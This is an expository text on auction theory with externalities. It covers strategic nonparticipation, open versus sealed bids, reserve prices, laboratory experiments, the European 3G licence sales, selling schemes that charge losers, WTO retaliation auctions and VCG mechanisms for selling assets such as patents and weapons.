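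A company that owns a technology can also choose its competitor. In a case that Jehiel and Moldovanu take from a 1990 paper by Rockett, Du Pont faced an antitrust suit in 1947 over its alleged monopoly of cellophane. It cancelled a large expansion of its own capacity and licensed Olin Industries, a fairly small firm. This allowed Du Pont to argue in court that the market now had three producers, but it also seems to have wanted to keep out Dow Chemical, a much more dangerous competitor.

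A party that wants to stay out needs a way to show that it will. Many tenders require bidders to buy a prospectus and deposit a bond by a fixed deadline, so a party can stay out by missing the deadline. Where candidates must lobby to become finalists, as cities do for the Olympic Games, a party can decline to lobby. An American sports team could sign another player in the same position, or spend up to the league's limit, before the bidding for a star begins. Jehiel and Moldovanu don't know of any team that has done this on purpose, and they concede that none of these methods is perfect. The methods also work only if the remaining bidders know who has withdrawn.

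A seller can therefore discourage strategic nonparticipation by keeping the list of bidders secret. In the three-firm example, secrecy could raise the price by up to 6, from 8 to 14. But *Who else is bidding?* (Das Varma, 2002) finds that if the set of bidders is fixed, announcing their identities increases total surplus, because each bidder can then judge more accurately what winning is worth to it. Secrecy looks more attractive when the seller's main worry is that bidders will stay away.

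### Sealed bids, open bidding and reserve prices

An open auction also lets bidders see who is still bidding. Suppose a bidder values the asset at 10 and has two rivals. It would lose 6 if the first rival won and nothing if the second did. In a sealed auction, it has to guess which rival would win if it didn't. Jehiel and Moldovanu report that in a symmetric second-price auction where harms are private, bidders add the average harm to their valuations, so this one would bid 13. In an open auction, it can wait until one rival drops out, then stop at 10 if the second rival remains or continue to 16 if the first does.

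*Standard Auctions with Identity-Dependent Externalities* (Das Varma, 2002) shows that when harms are large and not reciprocal, an open auction earns the seller more on average than sealed bids, because a bidder who stays in can keep bidding against the rival it fears if that rival also stays. When harms are reciprocal, the fears on each side cancel out, and valuations alone determine who wins.

The opposite can happen when one bidder's victory would harm several others, so Das Varma's conclusion does not carry over to that case. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities* (Hu, Kagel and colleagues, 2013) studies two established firms and an entrant. Valuations lie between 0 and 100, and each established firm loses 70 if the entrant wins. In an open auction, each established firm can see when it is safe to let the other block the entrant. While all three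 are still bidding, an established firm with a valuation of 50 or less should leave immediately, and one with a valuation of 80 should leave at 60. The established firm that remains will then bid up to 70 above its own valuation to stop the entrant. With sealed bids, neither can be sure that the other will block the entrant, so both bid more than they would without the threat. In computer simulations, sealed bids earn the seller more on average. They also give the entrant a better chance of winning.

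A seller can also set a reserve price, below which it will not sell. Jehiel and Moldovanu analyse this for a second-price auction with two bidders who each know only their own valuation. Suppose each would lose 50 if the other won. Without a reserve, each bids its valuation plus 50. With a reserve of R, parties with valuations below R don't bid, and those with valuations above R still add 50, so nobody bids between R and R + 50.

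The gap exists even though a party with a valuation just below R would pay more than R to keep the asset from its rival. With such a low valuation, it could win only if the rival did not bid, and in that case the seller would keep the asset even if the party did not bid either.

A reserve therefore makes the rival less likely to get the asset, which weakens the fear behind the high bids. Suppose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and keeping the asset is worth 25 to the seller. Without harms, the best reserve would be 62.5, but with harms of 50, the seller does best with no reserve and earns about 83 on average. Having no reserve remains best until keeping the asset is worth about 81 to the seller, so the seller may be willing to accept less than the asset is worth to it.

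Such a seller sells too often. The sale benefits the seller and the two bidders together only if the winner's valuation exceeds 75, the sum of the seller's 25 and the loser's 50. (Jehiel and Moldovanu give the equivalent of 78, but their own formula gives 75.) Textbook monopolists, by contrast, sell too seldom.

An entry fee has the same effect as a reserve when the externality is harmful. With these numbers, a reserve of 50 corresponds to a fee of 25. A party with a valuation of 50 would win only if its rival stayed out, which happens half the time, so the chance of winning is worth 25 to it. The two tools differ when the loser benefits from the sale, as can happen when two firms bid to take over a third and the loser will face fewer competitors. Each bidder then hopes the other will buy. With a reserve, bidders with a range of valuations all bid exactly the reserve price, so the asset can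 go to the one with the lower valuation. But if the loser's benefit doesn't depend on the winner's private valuation, a suitable reserve still earns the seller more than any entry fee.

### Laboratory auctions

Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on 120 undergraduates in Chengdu, China. Each auction had three bidders, and subjects kept their role as entrant or established firm for 25 paid rounds. Forty-five subjects took part in open auctions, 45 in first-price sealed auctions, and 30 in sealed auctions without any harm. They set the harm at 70 because a harm of 20 had hardly affected bidding in an earlier experiment. The results come from the last 12 rounds, when subjects had some experience.

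| | Open, predicted | Open, actual | Sealed, predicted | Sealed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue | 63.7 | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| Highest value won, counting the harm avoided | 100% | 76.7% | 85.6% | 66.1% |
| Entrant won | 0.6% | 9.4% | 17.8% | 20.0% |

Subjects left the blocking to each other less often than they should have in theory. Established firms with valuations of 50 or less should always have left before the price started rising, but they did so 34.7% of the time, and eight of the 30 firms never did. Even the 34.7% may be too high, because if two bidders left at zero, they had to bid for the right to do so. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have suggested to subjects that leaving was valuable.

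The subjects who remained did bid against the entrant. Fear of harm also raised bids substantially in the sealed auctions. The researchers' fitted curves put the bid of an established firm with a valuation of 20 at about 46, compared with about 17 for a bidder with the same valuation in the auctions without harm.

Entrants in the open auctions had no reason to bid above their valuations, but 68.7% of those who dropped out second did. Hu and colleagues suspect spite, since an entrant that knows its opponent will keep bidding can push up the price fairly safely. This overbidding may be why revenue did not differ significantly between the two formats. The difference in how often the entrant won just missed the usual standard of significance, with only three sessions of each format.

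The efficiency figures also overstate how good the entrant's victories were, because they count the harm to only one established firm. Each victory harmed both, for a total of 140. Since the entrant could gain at most 100, every sale to it made the three bidders worse off as a group.

When several units are for sale, bidders can share them instead of competing for them all. *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multi-Unit License Auctions* (Goeree, Offerman and Sloof, 2004) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Amsterdam bid for six identical licences in fixed groups of three, each with two established firms and an entrant. Each bidder could buy up to three licences, and both established firms suffered the same harm if the entrant bought any at all. In some groups there was no harm, and the three roles were identical.

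The open auction had two equilibria. In one, the established firms each demanded three licences and bid above their valuations to shut out the entrant. In the other, all three bidders asked for two licences each, and the auction ended immediately at a price of zero. Sharing remains an equilibrium however large the harm from entry is, because neither established firm can shut out the entrant alone. If one demands three licences and the other only two, one licence is left for the entrant.

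| Harm to each established firm | Open, predicted if bidders compete | Open, predicted if they share | Open, actual revenue | Sealed, actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 162.8 | 0 | 39.6 | 151.9 |
| 50 | 197.1 | 0 | 93.0 | 182.3 |
| 100 | 234.0 | 0 | 102.0 | 196.4 |

Revenue was much higher in the sealed auctions, where winners paid their own bids. In the open auctions, zero was the most common revenue at every level of harm. A final round with stakes ten times as high produced similar results, so carelessness over small sums is unlikely to explain the sharing. Goeree and colleagues found that the entrant bought licences about equally often in both formats. This differs from the single-unit experiment, probably because sharing lets the entrant in whatever its valuation. A seller that wants competition could welcome sharing, although it would give up much of its revenue and some licences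 would go to firms that value them less.

*An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested auctions in which one of three bidders harmed or helped the other two by winning, and everyone knew the payoffs. When the effect was harmful, each of the other two could free ride by leaving the blocking to the other. When it was beneficial, both had to hold back to let the third bidder win. Failures to coordinate on holding back were more common than free riding. Park and colleagues conclude that people react more strongly to the prospect of harm than of benefit, which fits the Chengdu subjects' reluctance to leave the blocking to someone else.

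*Auctions with Externalities* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of that study, reports that subjects often bid too much, particularly in second-price auctions. Those auctions raised more money than first-price ones but were less efficient, especially when the effect was harmful, and subjects did not improve with practice. A forecast based on equilibrium bids would therefore probably underestimate prices and overestimate how often the right party wins. But all these subjects were told how large the harm was, whereas companies and governments have to estimate it.

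### The European phone licences

According to Klemperer (2001), the third-generation (3G) phone licences that European countries sold around 2000 were worth similar amounts, but revenue ranged from 20 euros per person in Switzerland to 650 in the United Kingdom. He attributes the differences to auction designs that made collusion easier and failed to attract entrants, and to the order in which countries held their sales. Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the British government, so he had an interest in this explanation, but differences in the licences themselves seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

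Future competition also mattered. In *The European UMTS/IMT-2000 Licence Auctions*, Jehiel and Moldovanu compare the auction results with a model in which a licence's value depends mainly on who else will be in the market. They argue that governments should actively encourage entry, because consumers benefit from it but don't bid.

*License Auctions and Market Structure* (Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2004) shows that selling more licences need not increase competition, and it can backfire. Suppose two established firms want to keep out an entrant. If there is one licence, each firm is tempted to free-ride by leaving the other to buy it, so the entrant sometimes gets in. If there are two, each established firm can buy one, and neither can rely on the other to keep the entrant out.

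Letting bidders decide how much spectrum to buy carries a similar risk. In an example inspired by the German sale, Jehiel and Moldovanu consider five firms bidding for four identical blocks. One block is enough to run a network, and a firm may buy two. Suppose a firm earns 4 with one block in a market of three firms, and 10 with two blocks in a market of two. An entrant will pay at most 4 for one block. A firm that already has one will pay up to 6 for a second block that keeps the entrant out. Two firms therefore buy all four blocks at 4 each, and consumers get a duopoly. If the government instead offered one large licence and two small ones, there would be three networks.

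Trying to push out a competitor can also fail at great expense. *A Stylized Model of the German UMTS Auction* examines an open auction in which a dominant firm raises the price to drive out the weakest entrant. If the entrant stays, the dominant firm has paid more without removing it, so it may sensibly stop bidding earlier than its valuation would suggest. High prices alone do not prove that a firm tried to push out a competitor. The paper also cites other explanations from a study for the Dutch finance ministry, including excessive optimism about profits, managers' fear for their reputations, and the winner's curse, in which the bidder that most overestimates an asset wins it.

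## Designing a sale in which the losers also pay

In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, so the seller earns nothing from a loser, even one that cares a great deal about the result. Jehiel and colleagues work out how much a seller could earn by charging everyone. They begin with the simplest case, in which everybody knows how much each party values the asset and how much it would be harmed if another party got it, and the seller will carry out any plan it announces.

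### A separate threat for each party

The seller goes through four steps:

1. For each party j, find the holder that would harm it most. Call the size of that harm j's worst fear, w_j. If no possible holder would harm j, then w_j is zero.
2. Announce that if j alone refuses to take part, this most feared holder will get the asset.
3. If everyone accepts, choose the outcome with the highest joint value, which may be to keep the asset.
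4. Charge each party the gap between its payoff in that outcome and its payoff under the threat.

In the first example, with buyers A, B and C, the best outcome is a sale to C, which has a joint value of 4.

| Party | Threatened holder | Payoff under the threat | Payoff from a sale to C, before payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| B | A | −7 | 1 | 8 |
| C | A | −4 | 5 | 9 |

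The seller collects 18, compared with about 13 in an ordinary auction where all three bid, and the asset goes to C instead of B. Of the 8 that B pays, 7 is for keeping the asset from A, and 1 is for the small benefit B gets when C has it. After paying, every party is exactly as badly off as if the seller had carried out the threat against it.

### The revenue formula

The payment from each party is its payoff in the chosen outcome plus its worst fear. Across all the parties, the payoffs add up to the joint value. The seller therefore earns

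revenue = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n) + the larger of zero and the best joint value

or, in the example, 3 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 18.

No other rules can earn the seller more. Party j can refuse, pay nothing and guarantee itself at least −w_j, so it must end up with at least that much in any equilibrium. Payments don't change the joint value, so the seller gets the joint value of the outcome minus what the buyers end up with. This is largest when the joint value is as high as possible and every buyer j gets exactly −w_j, which the four steps achieve.

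The formula also shows why a seller interested only in money picks the efficient outcome. The worst fears depend on the harm table and not on who gets the asset when everyone accepts, so once the threats are in place, each extra unit of joint value adds a unit of revenue. Any harm the sale would do to the seller is also subtracted from the joint value. Jehiel and Moldovanu regard this result as a version of the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will reach the outcome with the highest total value, whoever owns what at the start. Although the efficient sale to C creates a joint value of 4, the three buyers together end up 14 worse off than if the asset had not existed.

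### Why everybody takes part

A threat against a lone refuser works only if each party expects the others to accept. Suppose the seller kept the asset whenever two or more parties refused. Then all three buyers could refuse, and none could gain by changing its mind alone. Each would get a payoff of zero, much better than what it gets by accepting.

Jehiel and colleagues close this gap by fixing in advance what happens for every possible group of participants. If two or more parties refuse, the asset goes to whichever remaining party comes first on an arbitrary list. Each participant then pays slightly less than the difference between its payoff and what it would have had by refusing, given the others' choices. For example, if A and B both refuse, C gets the asset and pays just under 5, because the seller would have kept it if C had also refused.

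Accepting is now better than refusing by that tiny amount whatever the others do, so it is a strictly dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to accept. The rules sometimes require the seller to pay a participant, but never when all accept. The buyers would still be better off if they all refused, but unless they could hold each other to refusing, any one of them could gain by accepting.

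### Getting paid to keep a patent

In the three-firm patent example, a sale to firm 3 has a negative joint value with either improvement, so the seller keeps the patent. Firm 3 pays nothing because no sale to another firm would harm it. Firms 1 and 2 would be hurt most by a sale to firm 3, and each pays the full amount it would lose from that sale.

| Who pays | Firm 3's cost would fall to 35 | Firm 3's cost would fall to 25 |
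|---|---|---|
| The winner, in an ordinary auction where all three bid | 51.6; firm 1 or 2 wins | 173.4; firm 3 wins |
| Only the winner, but the seller can make threats | 60.9; firm 1 or 2 wins | 239.1; firm 3 wins |
| Anyone the seller can threaten | 121.9; the seller keeps it | 346.9; the seller keeps it |

The middle row separates two sources of revenue. With the larger improvement, the seller gains 65.7 over the auction just by making firm 3 a take-it-or-leave-it offer at its full valuation. Charging the losers adds another 107.8. With the smaller improvement, charging both rivals instead of one doubles the revenue. Neither rival can rely on the other to keep the patent from firm 3, because firm 3 gets it if either refuses.

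A seller does best by keeping the asset whenever each possible buyer would do more total harm to others than it would gain. Jehiel and colleagues treat Ukraine's arsenal as such a case. They also mention a 1994 agreement in which China promised not to sell M-9 and M-11 missiles to Arab countries, and the United States in return lifted a year-old embargo on satellite exports to China. The United States thus paid in kind by ending a penalty it had imposed, which probably cost it much less than a cash payment of the same value to China.

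### When the others benefit

The scheme works differently if a sale helps those who don't buy. Suppose three neighbouring countries might buy a method for wiping out a crop pest. The buyer would gain 4 and each of the other two would gain 3, so every harm in the table is −3. Each country would pay only 1 to be the buyer rather than let another country buy, and each hopes that another will. An ordinary auction might bring in about 1. If the seller needed 5 to cover its costs, there would be no sale, even though the three countries together would gain 10 from one.

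Jehiel and colleagues compare such an asset to a public good that a single party supplies and others are tempted to free ride on. The seller's harshest threat is now to keep the asset, which leaves a country that refuses with zero. Every country's worst fear is therefore zero, and the seller can collect the full 10, with 4 from the buyer and 3 from each neighbour. This covers its costs, so the sale goes ahead. The seller still takes everything it can, but no country ends up worse off than it started. When the sale harms others, by contrast, part of the seller's revenue comes out of what the buyers had before.

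### Is it extortion?

A seller who collects 346.9 for shelving a patent looks much like an extortionist. In *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, Hardin traces the word "blackmail" to the tribute that English people near the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. Hardin argues that this was an ordinary exchange of services if the chieftains were protecting them against other raiders, but not if the payments bought protection from the chieftains' own raids.

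The patent's owner falls somewhere between the two. Firm 3 would do the damage, but only with the owner's help. One way to divide the money is by what the owner gives up. It could have sold the larger improvement to firm 3 for up to 239.1, so 239.1 of the 346.9 compensates it for forgoing that sale, and the remaining 107.8 comes from the threat alone. For the smaller improvement, 51.6 is compensation and 70.3 comes from the threat. The threat against buyer A in the first example is harder to defend, because the seller would give the asset to B, even though C would offer more, purely to make refusal unpleasant for A.

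One reply, drawing on Coase's reasoning, is that the complaint is about who should have the money, and a legislator can decide that without changing what happens to the asset. Suppose the law required the owner to compensate anyone harmed by a sale. Selling the larger improvement to firm 3 would then bring in at most 239.1 and cost 346.9 in compensation, so the owner would keep the patent, as before, but earn nothing. The reply is sound for an asset that somebody already owns, but the money also affects what people try to own in the first place.

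### Rewarding the owners of dangerous things

Each extra unit of worst fear brings the seller an extra unit of revenue, even if nobody ever uses the asset. Suppose the larger improvement costs 300 to develop. An inventor who can charge the losers spends 300, collects 346.9 and shelves the result. The inventor is 46.9 better off, and the two rivals together are 346.9 worse off. Consumers gain nothing, so the 300 is wasted. If the inventor had to compensate the rivals for a sale, and so could not charge them for withholding one, it would not have developed the improvement.

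A seller can also raise its revenue by finding a buyer the others fear more. Add to the first example a buyer D that has no use for the asset and isn't affected by who else holds it, but would harm A, B and C by 10 each if it got the asset. The worst harms that A, B and C could suffer now add up to 30 instead of 14, and the seller's revenue rises from 18 to 34. D never gets the asset or pays anything. Outside the model, where nobody knows the harms exactly, the seller would have a strong incentive to exaggerate D's interest. Anyone who pays to prevent a sale should therefore want good evidence that the feared buyer exists.

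The defence is strongest for an owner who acquired the asset without trying to, as Ukraine did. Paying such an owner cannot encourage an acquisition that has already happened, although it may encourage others to acquire similar assets. The payers can reduce that risk by covering only the cost of disposal, so that holding the asset brings no profit, or by paying for its destruction rather than a promise to withhold it, so that they don't have to pay again. But an owner offered only its costs may prefer to sell. If the harm is large and the sale is imminent, it may be right to pay more and accept some bad incentives, though this is much harder to justify as a standing policy.

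### People who are not at the table

Consumers are not party to the sale, so the seller ignores them. With the larger improvement, the seller keeps the patent, and society forgoes the net gain of 105.5.

Jehiel and Moldovanu reply that a seller who cares about consumers can add consumers' gain to the joint value in the formula. A government would then sell the larger improvement to firm 3 for 239.1 and charge firms 1 and 2 nothing, because the outcome they fear occurs. The government would earn 107.8 less than if it withheld the patent, but consumers would gain about twice that. It would still withhold the patent on the smaller improvement.

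A private owner has no such concern for consumers, so a regulator might consider forbidding payments from losers. In the patent example, this ban works well. The seller's best option is then the middle row of the table, in which firm 3 gets the larger improvement and one of its rivals shelves the smaller one, and both results are right for society. With buyers A, B and C, however, the ban reduces joint value. The seller would earn most by threatening B with a sale to A and charging B 15 for the asset, which would yield a joint value of 2 instead of the 4 available from a sale to C. A blanket ban could therefore prevent some good outcomes, and a regulator would need to know roughly how the harms compare with the gains.

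The seller could also invite the missing party, but this may not make that party better off. Suppose, as before, that C's ownership would harm a fourth country by 6, and that this country is indifferent to ownership by either of the other two buyers. If the seller leaves the country out, C gets the asset and the country loses 6. If the seller includes it, the joint value of a sale to C drops to −2, so B gets the asset. The fourth country then pays 6 to avoid a harm of 6, so it is no better off, but the allocation improves and the seller's revenue rises from 18 to 22.

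### Selling the right to retaliate

Trade disputes offer a case where the party that fears a sale can openly bid to prevent it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to limit their tariffs, or taxes on imports. If a member breaks its promise and doesn't put things right, the WTO can authorise the injured country to raise its own tariffs in return. But a small country often cannot retaliate effectively against a large one. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting countries trade the right to retaliate. *The Case for Auctioning Countermeasures in the WTO* (Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger, 2003) analyses what would happen if the injured country auctioned that right.

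In the model, two countries import a good from the offender, and the winner of the auction may raise its tariff on that good by a fixed amount. The higher tariff lowers the world price, so both importing countries get the good more cheaply from the offender. It also protects the winner's own producers. Each government gives its producers' profits a weight between 1 (the same as everyone else's income) and 2, and only that government knows its weight.

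Take a starting tariff of zero and a permitted rise equal to a fifth of the original price. On a scale where the offender loses 100 from retaliation, their formulas give these gains:

| Government's weight on its producers | Gain from retaliating | Gain if the other country retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 85 | 5 |

Each government wants someone to retaliate, but a government with a weight below 1.2 would rather the other did it. Bagwell and colleagues show that, as a result, both countries sometimes decline to bid, even with no reserve price, and the right to retaliate goes unused although either would have gained from using it.

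The result changes if the offender can bid to retire the right. It bears the whole loss of 100 from retaliation, while no importing country gains more than 85 by winning. If the reserve price is low enough, the offender wins in every equilibrium, at a price between 85 and 100, and there is no retaliation. The injured country earns more than it would if the offender couldn't bid. In effect, the offender pays the injured country not to sell, in an ordinary auction without any special threats.

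That prediction is somewhat fragile. In the equilibrium that Bagwell and colleagues construct, the offender does not lower its bid because the importing countries bid just as much. Almost all of them bid more than winning is worth to them, which is safe only because they expect to lose the tie. If governments with high weights are rare and no country bids more than winning is worth to it, there is no equilibrium in which the offender always wins.

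Retiring the right is not always efficient either, at least by the governments' own standards. If the importing countries have weights of 2 and 1, retaliation by the first gives the two countries 85 + 55 = 140, which exceeds the offender's 100. If both have a weight of 1, they gain only 90 together, so retiring the right is better. Bagwell and colleagues find that excluding the offender gives the higher expected total when the offender puts little extra weight on its exporters and the permitted tariff rise is small. But this total counts a politician's partiality to domestic producers as a real gain, which a voter might well dispute.

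If the weights were known, the scheme of Jehiel and colleagues would do better on both counts. In the first case, the injured country would sell to the government with the higher weight and collect 140 from the two importers. In the second, it would retire the right and collect 100 from the offender.

The extortion objection is weaker here than for the patent, because the offender has broken a promise and the permitted retaliation reflects the size of the violation. The prospect of revenue could still lead countries to bring too many disputes, as Bagwell and colleagues acknowledge, but they also expect large countries to keep their promises more often and poor countries to be able to pay for lawyers. An auction might seldom be necessary. In their model, an offender that can offer compensation beforehand always pays the injured country what the auction would have raised, even if the offender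 could not have bid in it. However, real governments rarely settle WTO disputes in cash.

A seller in this position would not know the weights. Chen and Potipiti (2010), in *Optimal selling mechanisms with countervailing positive externalities*, derive the revenue-maximizing sale for such a setting and apply it to retaliation rights. They find that the seller normally earns the most by bunching, which means treating buyers with different private preferences the same way.

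## Selling when values and harms are private information

The scheme that collected 18 from A, B and C works only if the seller knows the whole harm table. In practice the parties know much of it and the seller doesn't, and a party that has to pay more when it fears more harm will understate that harm. A seller can get honest answers from parties about the harm they would suffer, but generally not about the harm they would cause. A phone company may know better than anyone how much it would suffer if a particular rival got the asset, and a government buying missiles may know better than anyone how likely it is to cause harm by using them or passing them on.

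### When each party knows what it would suffer

Suppose A, B and C each know their own payoff from every possible holder, and nobody else does. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves sale, which takes its name from the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, has three steps:

1. Each party reports its payoff from every possible holder.
2. The seller adds up the reports and chooses the outcome with the highest total.
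3. Each party pays the cost its report imposes on the others. This is the most the others could have had in total without it, minus their total in the chosen outcome.

If all three report honestly, the asset goes to C, the efficient buyer.

| Party | Best outcome for the other two | Their total in that outcome | Their total if C gets the asset | Payment | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C gets it | 6 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
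| B | A gets it | 6 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| C | B gets it | 5 | −1 | 6 | −1 |

B pays 3 although it doesn't get the asset, because without B's report the asset would go to A, and A and C together would be better off by 3.

Each party does best by reporting truthfully because its final payoff equals the joint value of the chosen outcome minus a sum that its own report cannot change. Each party therefore wants the seller to find the outcome with the highest joint value. Suppose A claims that the asset is worth 20 to it when it is really worth 10. A then wins, but the other two parties' total falls from 6 to −11, so A pays 17 and ends at −7 instead of the −2 it would get by reporting truthfully.

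Nobody gains by refusing to join either, if the seller would then hold the same kind of sale among the rest. If B refused, A would get the asset and B would end at −7. If C refused, B would get it and C would end at −3. A ends at −2 whether it joins or not. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, point out that honesty and efficiency are guaranteed no matter how many things each party privately knows, as long as its payoff depends only on the outcome and its own information.

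These rules raise little revenue. The seller collects 9 from A, B and C, half of what it could get if it knew their values and harms and could use threats. In the three-firm patent example, the seller earns nothing from the smaller improvement. Either rival's loss alone is enough to block a sale to firm 3, so neither report changes the outcome and neither rival pays. A private owner who could sell to firm 3 for up to 51.6 would be unlikely to choose these rules, though a government might.

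They are also easy for firms to manipulate by colluding. With the larger improvement, firms 1 and 2 should each pay about 66 to keep the patent from firm 3. If each claims that it would lose 300, either claim alone exceeds firm 3's gain of 239.1, so neither firm pays anything. The same claims would work even if their real losses were trivial.

When one buyer's ownership benefits the others, the sale may need a subsidy. The three countries that wanted to wipe out a crop pest would gain a total of 10, and the method cost the seller 5. Under these rules the buyer pays 1 and its neighbours pay nothing, which leaves the seller 4 short.

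### One bid for many fears

Asking every party for its payoff from every possible holder is cumbersome, and in most auctions each bidder submits a single number. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, study what a seller can achieve with such bids. Each bidder privately knows its own valuation and the harm it would suffer if a given rival won, and the bidders are symmetric before they learn this information.

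In this setting, bidders in a second-price auction add the average harm to their valuations. Suppose the highest rival bid is b. A bidder gets its valuation minus b if it wins. If it loses, it expects to suffer the average harm, because either rival is equally likely to have made that bid. Winning is therefore better exactly when b is below the valuation plus the average harm.

The seller cannot tell from the single number which rival the bidder fears. The bidder described earlier, who values the asset at 10 and would lose 6 to one rival and nothing to the other, bids 13. Suppose the feared rival values the asset at 12, the harmless one values it at 11, and neither fears anybody. The first bidder wins, for a joint value of 10. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves sale would instead give the asset to the harmless rival, for a joint value of 11.

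Among procedures that always sell, take single-number bids and treat all bidders alike, a second-price auction earns the most, provided the bids satisfy a standard regularity condition. With only two bidders, it earns the most of any procedure that always sells. But the seller cannot add an entry fee when ownership harms the losers, because a party with no chance of winning will see the asset go to somebody else whether or not it takes part, so it would pay nothing to join. The seller has to set terms that even a party with the lowest valuation and the mildest fears will accept, and parties with stronger fears benefit from those terms too.

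A reserve price can lower the seller's revenue. In an example from Jehiel and colleagues, two bidders have valuations and harms that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller earns 23/30 on average (about 0.767) without a reserve and, by their formula, about 0.744 with a reserve of 0.2.

A reserve helps the seller when one bidder bids above it and the other would have bid below it, because the winner then pays the reserve instead of the lower bid. But it also drives away bidders who would have offered much more than the reserve. In the earlier reserve-price example, a bidder who has no use for the asset but would lose 0.6 if the rival got it bids 0.6 without a reserve and nothing with a reserve of 0.2. On average, the lost bids are higher than the reserve.

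In return, the seller keeps the asset more often, but only in about 0.8% of cases. Keeping it would have to be worth about 2.8 to the seller to make up for the lost revenue, and no bid in this example can exceed 2. Jehiel and colleagues prove that a reserve between 0 and about 0.207 is never the best choice, whatever the asset is worth to the seller. As that value rises, the best reserve stays at zero and then jumps past 0.207.

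This differs from ordinary monopoly pricing. Mark Armstrong showed that a monopolist selling several products to customers who don't affect one another always gains by pricing out a few of those customers. The proof about small reserves covers only the two-bidder example, but it works because a reserve makes every bidder less afraid of losing, and that probably applies more widely.

### When the buyer knows what it would cause

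"How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons" takes up the opposite case, in which each buyer privately knows its own valuation and the harm it would do to the others. Jehiel and colleagues suggest that the buyer of a patent may privately know how much it would have to invest and how far its costs would then fall. The investment affects only the buyer's own valuation, while the fall in costs also harms its rivals.

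Suppose two buyers both value a weapon at 0.8, but one would do harm of 0.1 with it and the other 0.95. Under any rules, each buyer chooses among bids that carry some chance of winning and some expected payment. Because the harm falls on other people, both buyers rank these bids the same way. If the seller gives better terms to buyers who declare themselves harmless, the dangerous buyer will declare itself harmless too. Jehiel and colleagues prove that a buyer's chance of winning can therefore depend on its valuation but not on the harm it would cause. The best the seller can do is use the average harm.

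This result assumes that the seller has no other source of information and cannot make the buyer pay later for harm it causes. An inspection, a track record or an enforceable liability rule would each help. The seller can also learn about harm from bids if harm and valuation are correlated. For instance, if every buyer's harm is half its valuation, a bid that reveals the valuation also reveals the harm.

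### Virtual valuations

Even if harms didn't matter, buyers would understate their valuations. Suppose a seller names a price p to a single buyer whose valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Cutting the price slightly adds a sale at about p if the buyer's valuation is just below p. But the seller earns slightly less if the valuation is above p, which has probability 1 − p. The net gain from the cut is proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

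This is the virtual valuation, the extra revenue from selling to a buyer with a given valuation after allowing for what the seller must then leave to buyers with higher ones. In general, it is

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

where F(v) is the probability that a buyer's valuation is v or less, and f(v) is the density at v, meaning how likely valuations very close to v are. It is always below the true valuation, except at the very top, where the two are equal. A seller who wants revenue therefore turns away some buyers whom it would be efficient to serve.

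### An example with two buyers

Jehiel and colleagues combine these ideas in an example with two buyers. Each buyer's valuation, and the harm it would do to the other, are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and have nothing to do with each other. The average harm is therefore 1/2. The sale that earns the most works like this:

1. If one buyer refuses to take part, the other gets the asset for nothing. A buyer that refuses therefore expects to lose 1/2.
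2. If both take part, a sale to a buyer with valuation v brings in its virtual valuation, 2v − 1, but costs the other buyer 1/2 on average, which reduces what the seller can charge that buyer. The seller therefore sells to the buyer with the higher valuation only if 2v − 1 − 1/2 is at least zero, which means that v is at least 3/4.
3. A buyer with a valuation below 3/4 never wins. Its rival wins a quarter of the time, so by taking part it expects to lose 1/8 instead of 1/2. The seller can charge it the difference, 3/8.
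4. A buyer with a valuation above 3/4 pays v²/2 + v/2 + 9/32 on average. This rises from 15/16 at a valuation of 3/4 to 41/32 at a valuation of 1.

The seller can collect exactly these amounts by charging each buyer a fee of 3/8 and then holding a second-price auction with a reserve of 3/4. Buyers with valuations below the reserve don't bid, and the others bid their valuation plus the average harm of 1/2.

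| Source of revenue | Probability | Amount | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from both buyers | 1 | 3/4 | 72/96 |
| One buyer bids and pays the reserve | 3/8 | 3/4 | 27/96 |
| Both bid, and the winner pays the lower bid | 1/16 | 4/3 on average | 8/96 |
| Total | | | 107/96 |

The seller earns about 1.11 on average, although neither buyer values the asset at more than 1, and keeps the asset in 9 cases out of 16. An ordinary second-price auction without a fee or a reserve would earn 5/6. The fee can be this large because neither buyer knows how much the other would harm it, so both expect the same average harm. The seller therefore doesn't have to lower the fee for a buyer that expects unusually little harm.

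Without any harms, the best reserve would be 1/2. The reserve is higher here, even though the earlier finding was that a reserve weakens the fear behind high bids, because losers now pay as well. With a reserve of r, the seller can charge each buyer a fee of r/2 for the reduced risk that the other will get the asset.

With three or more buyers, the seller would threaten that if one stayed out, the asset would go to whichever remaining buyer reported that it would do the most harm. A buyer that expected to get the asset for free would have reason to exaggerate that harm. Jehiel and colleagues therefore suggest charging that buyer enough to leave it no better off than if the next most dangerous buyer had won.

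### Selling too much and too little

Suppose one of the two buyers values the asset at 0.8 and would do harm of 0.95, and the other values it at less than 0.8. The first buyer gets the asset, although the sale has a joint value of −0.15 and the seller should have kept it. Now suppose the first buyer values the asset at 0.7 and would do harm of only 0.1, and the other values it at less than 0.7. A sale to the first buyer would have a joint value of 0.6, but the seller keeps the asset because 0.7 is below the reserve.

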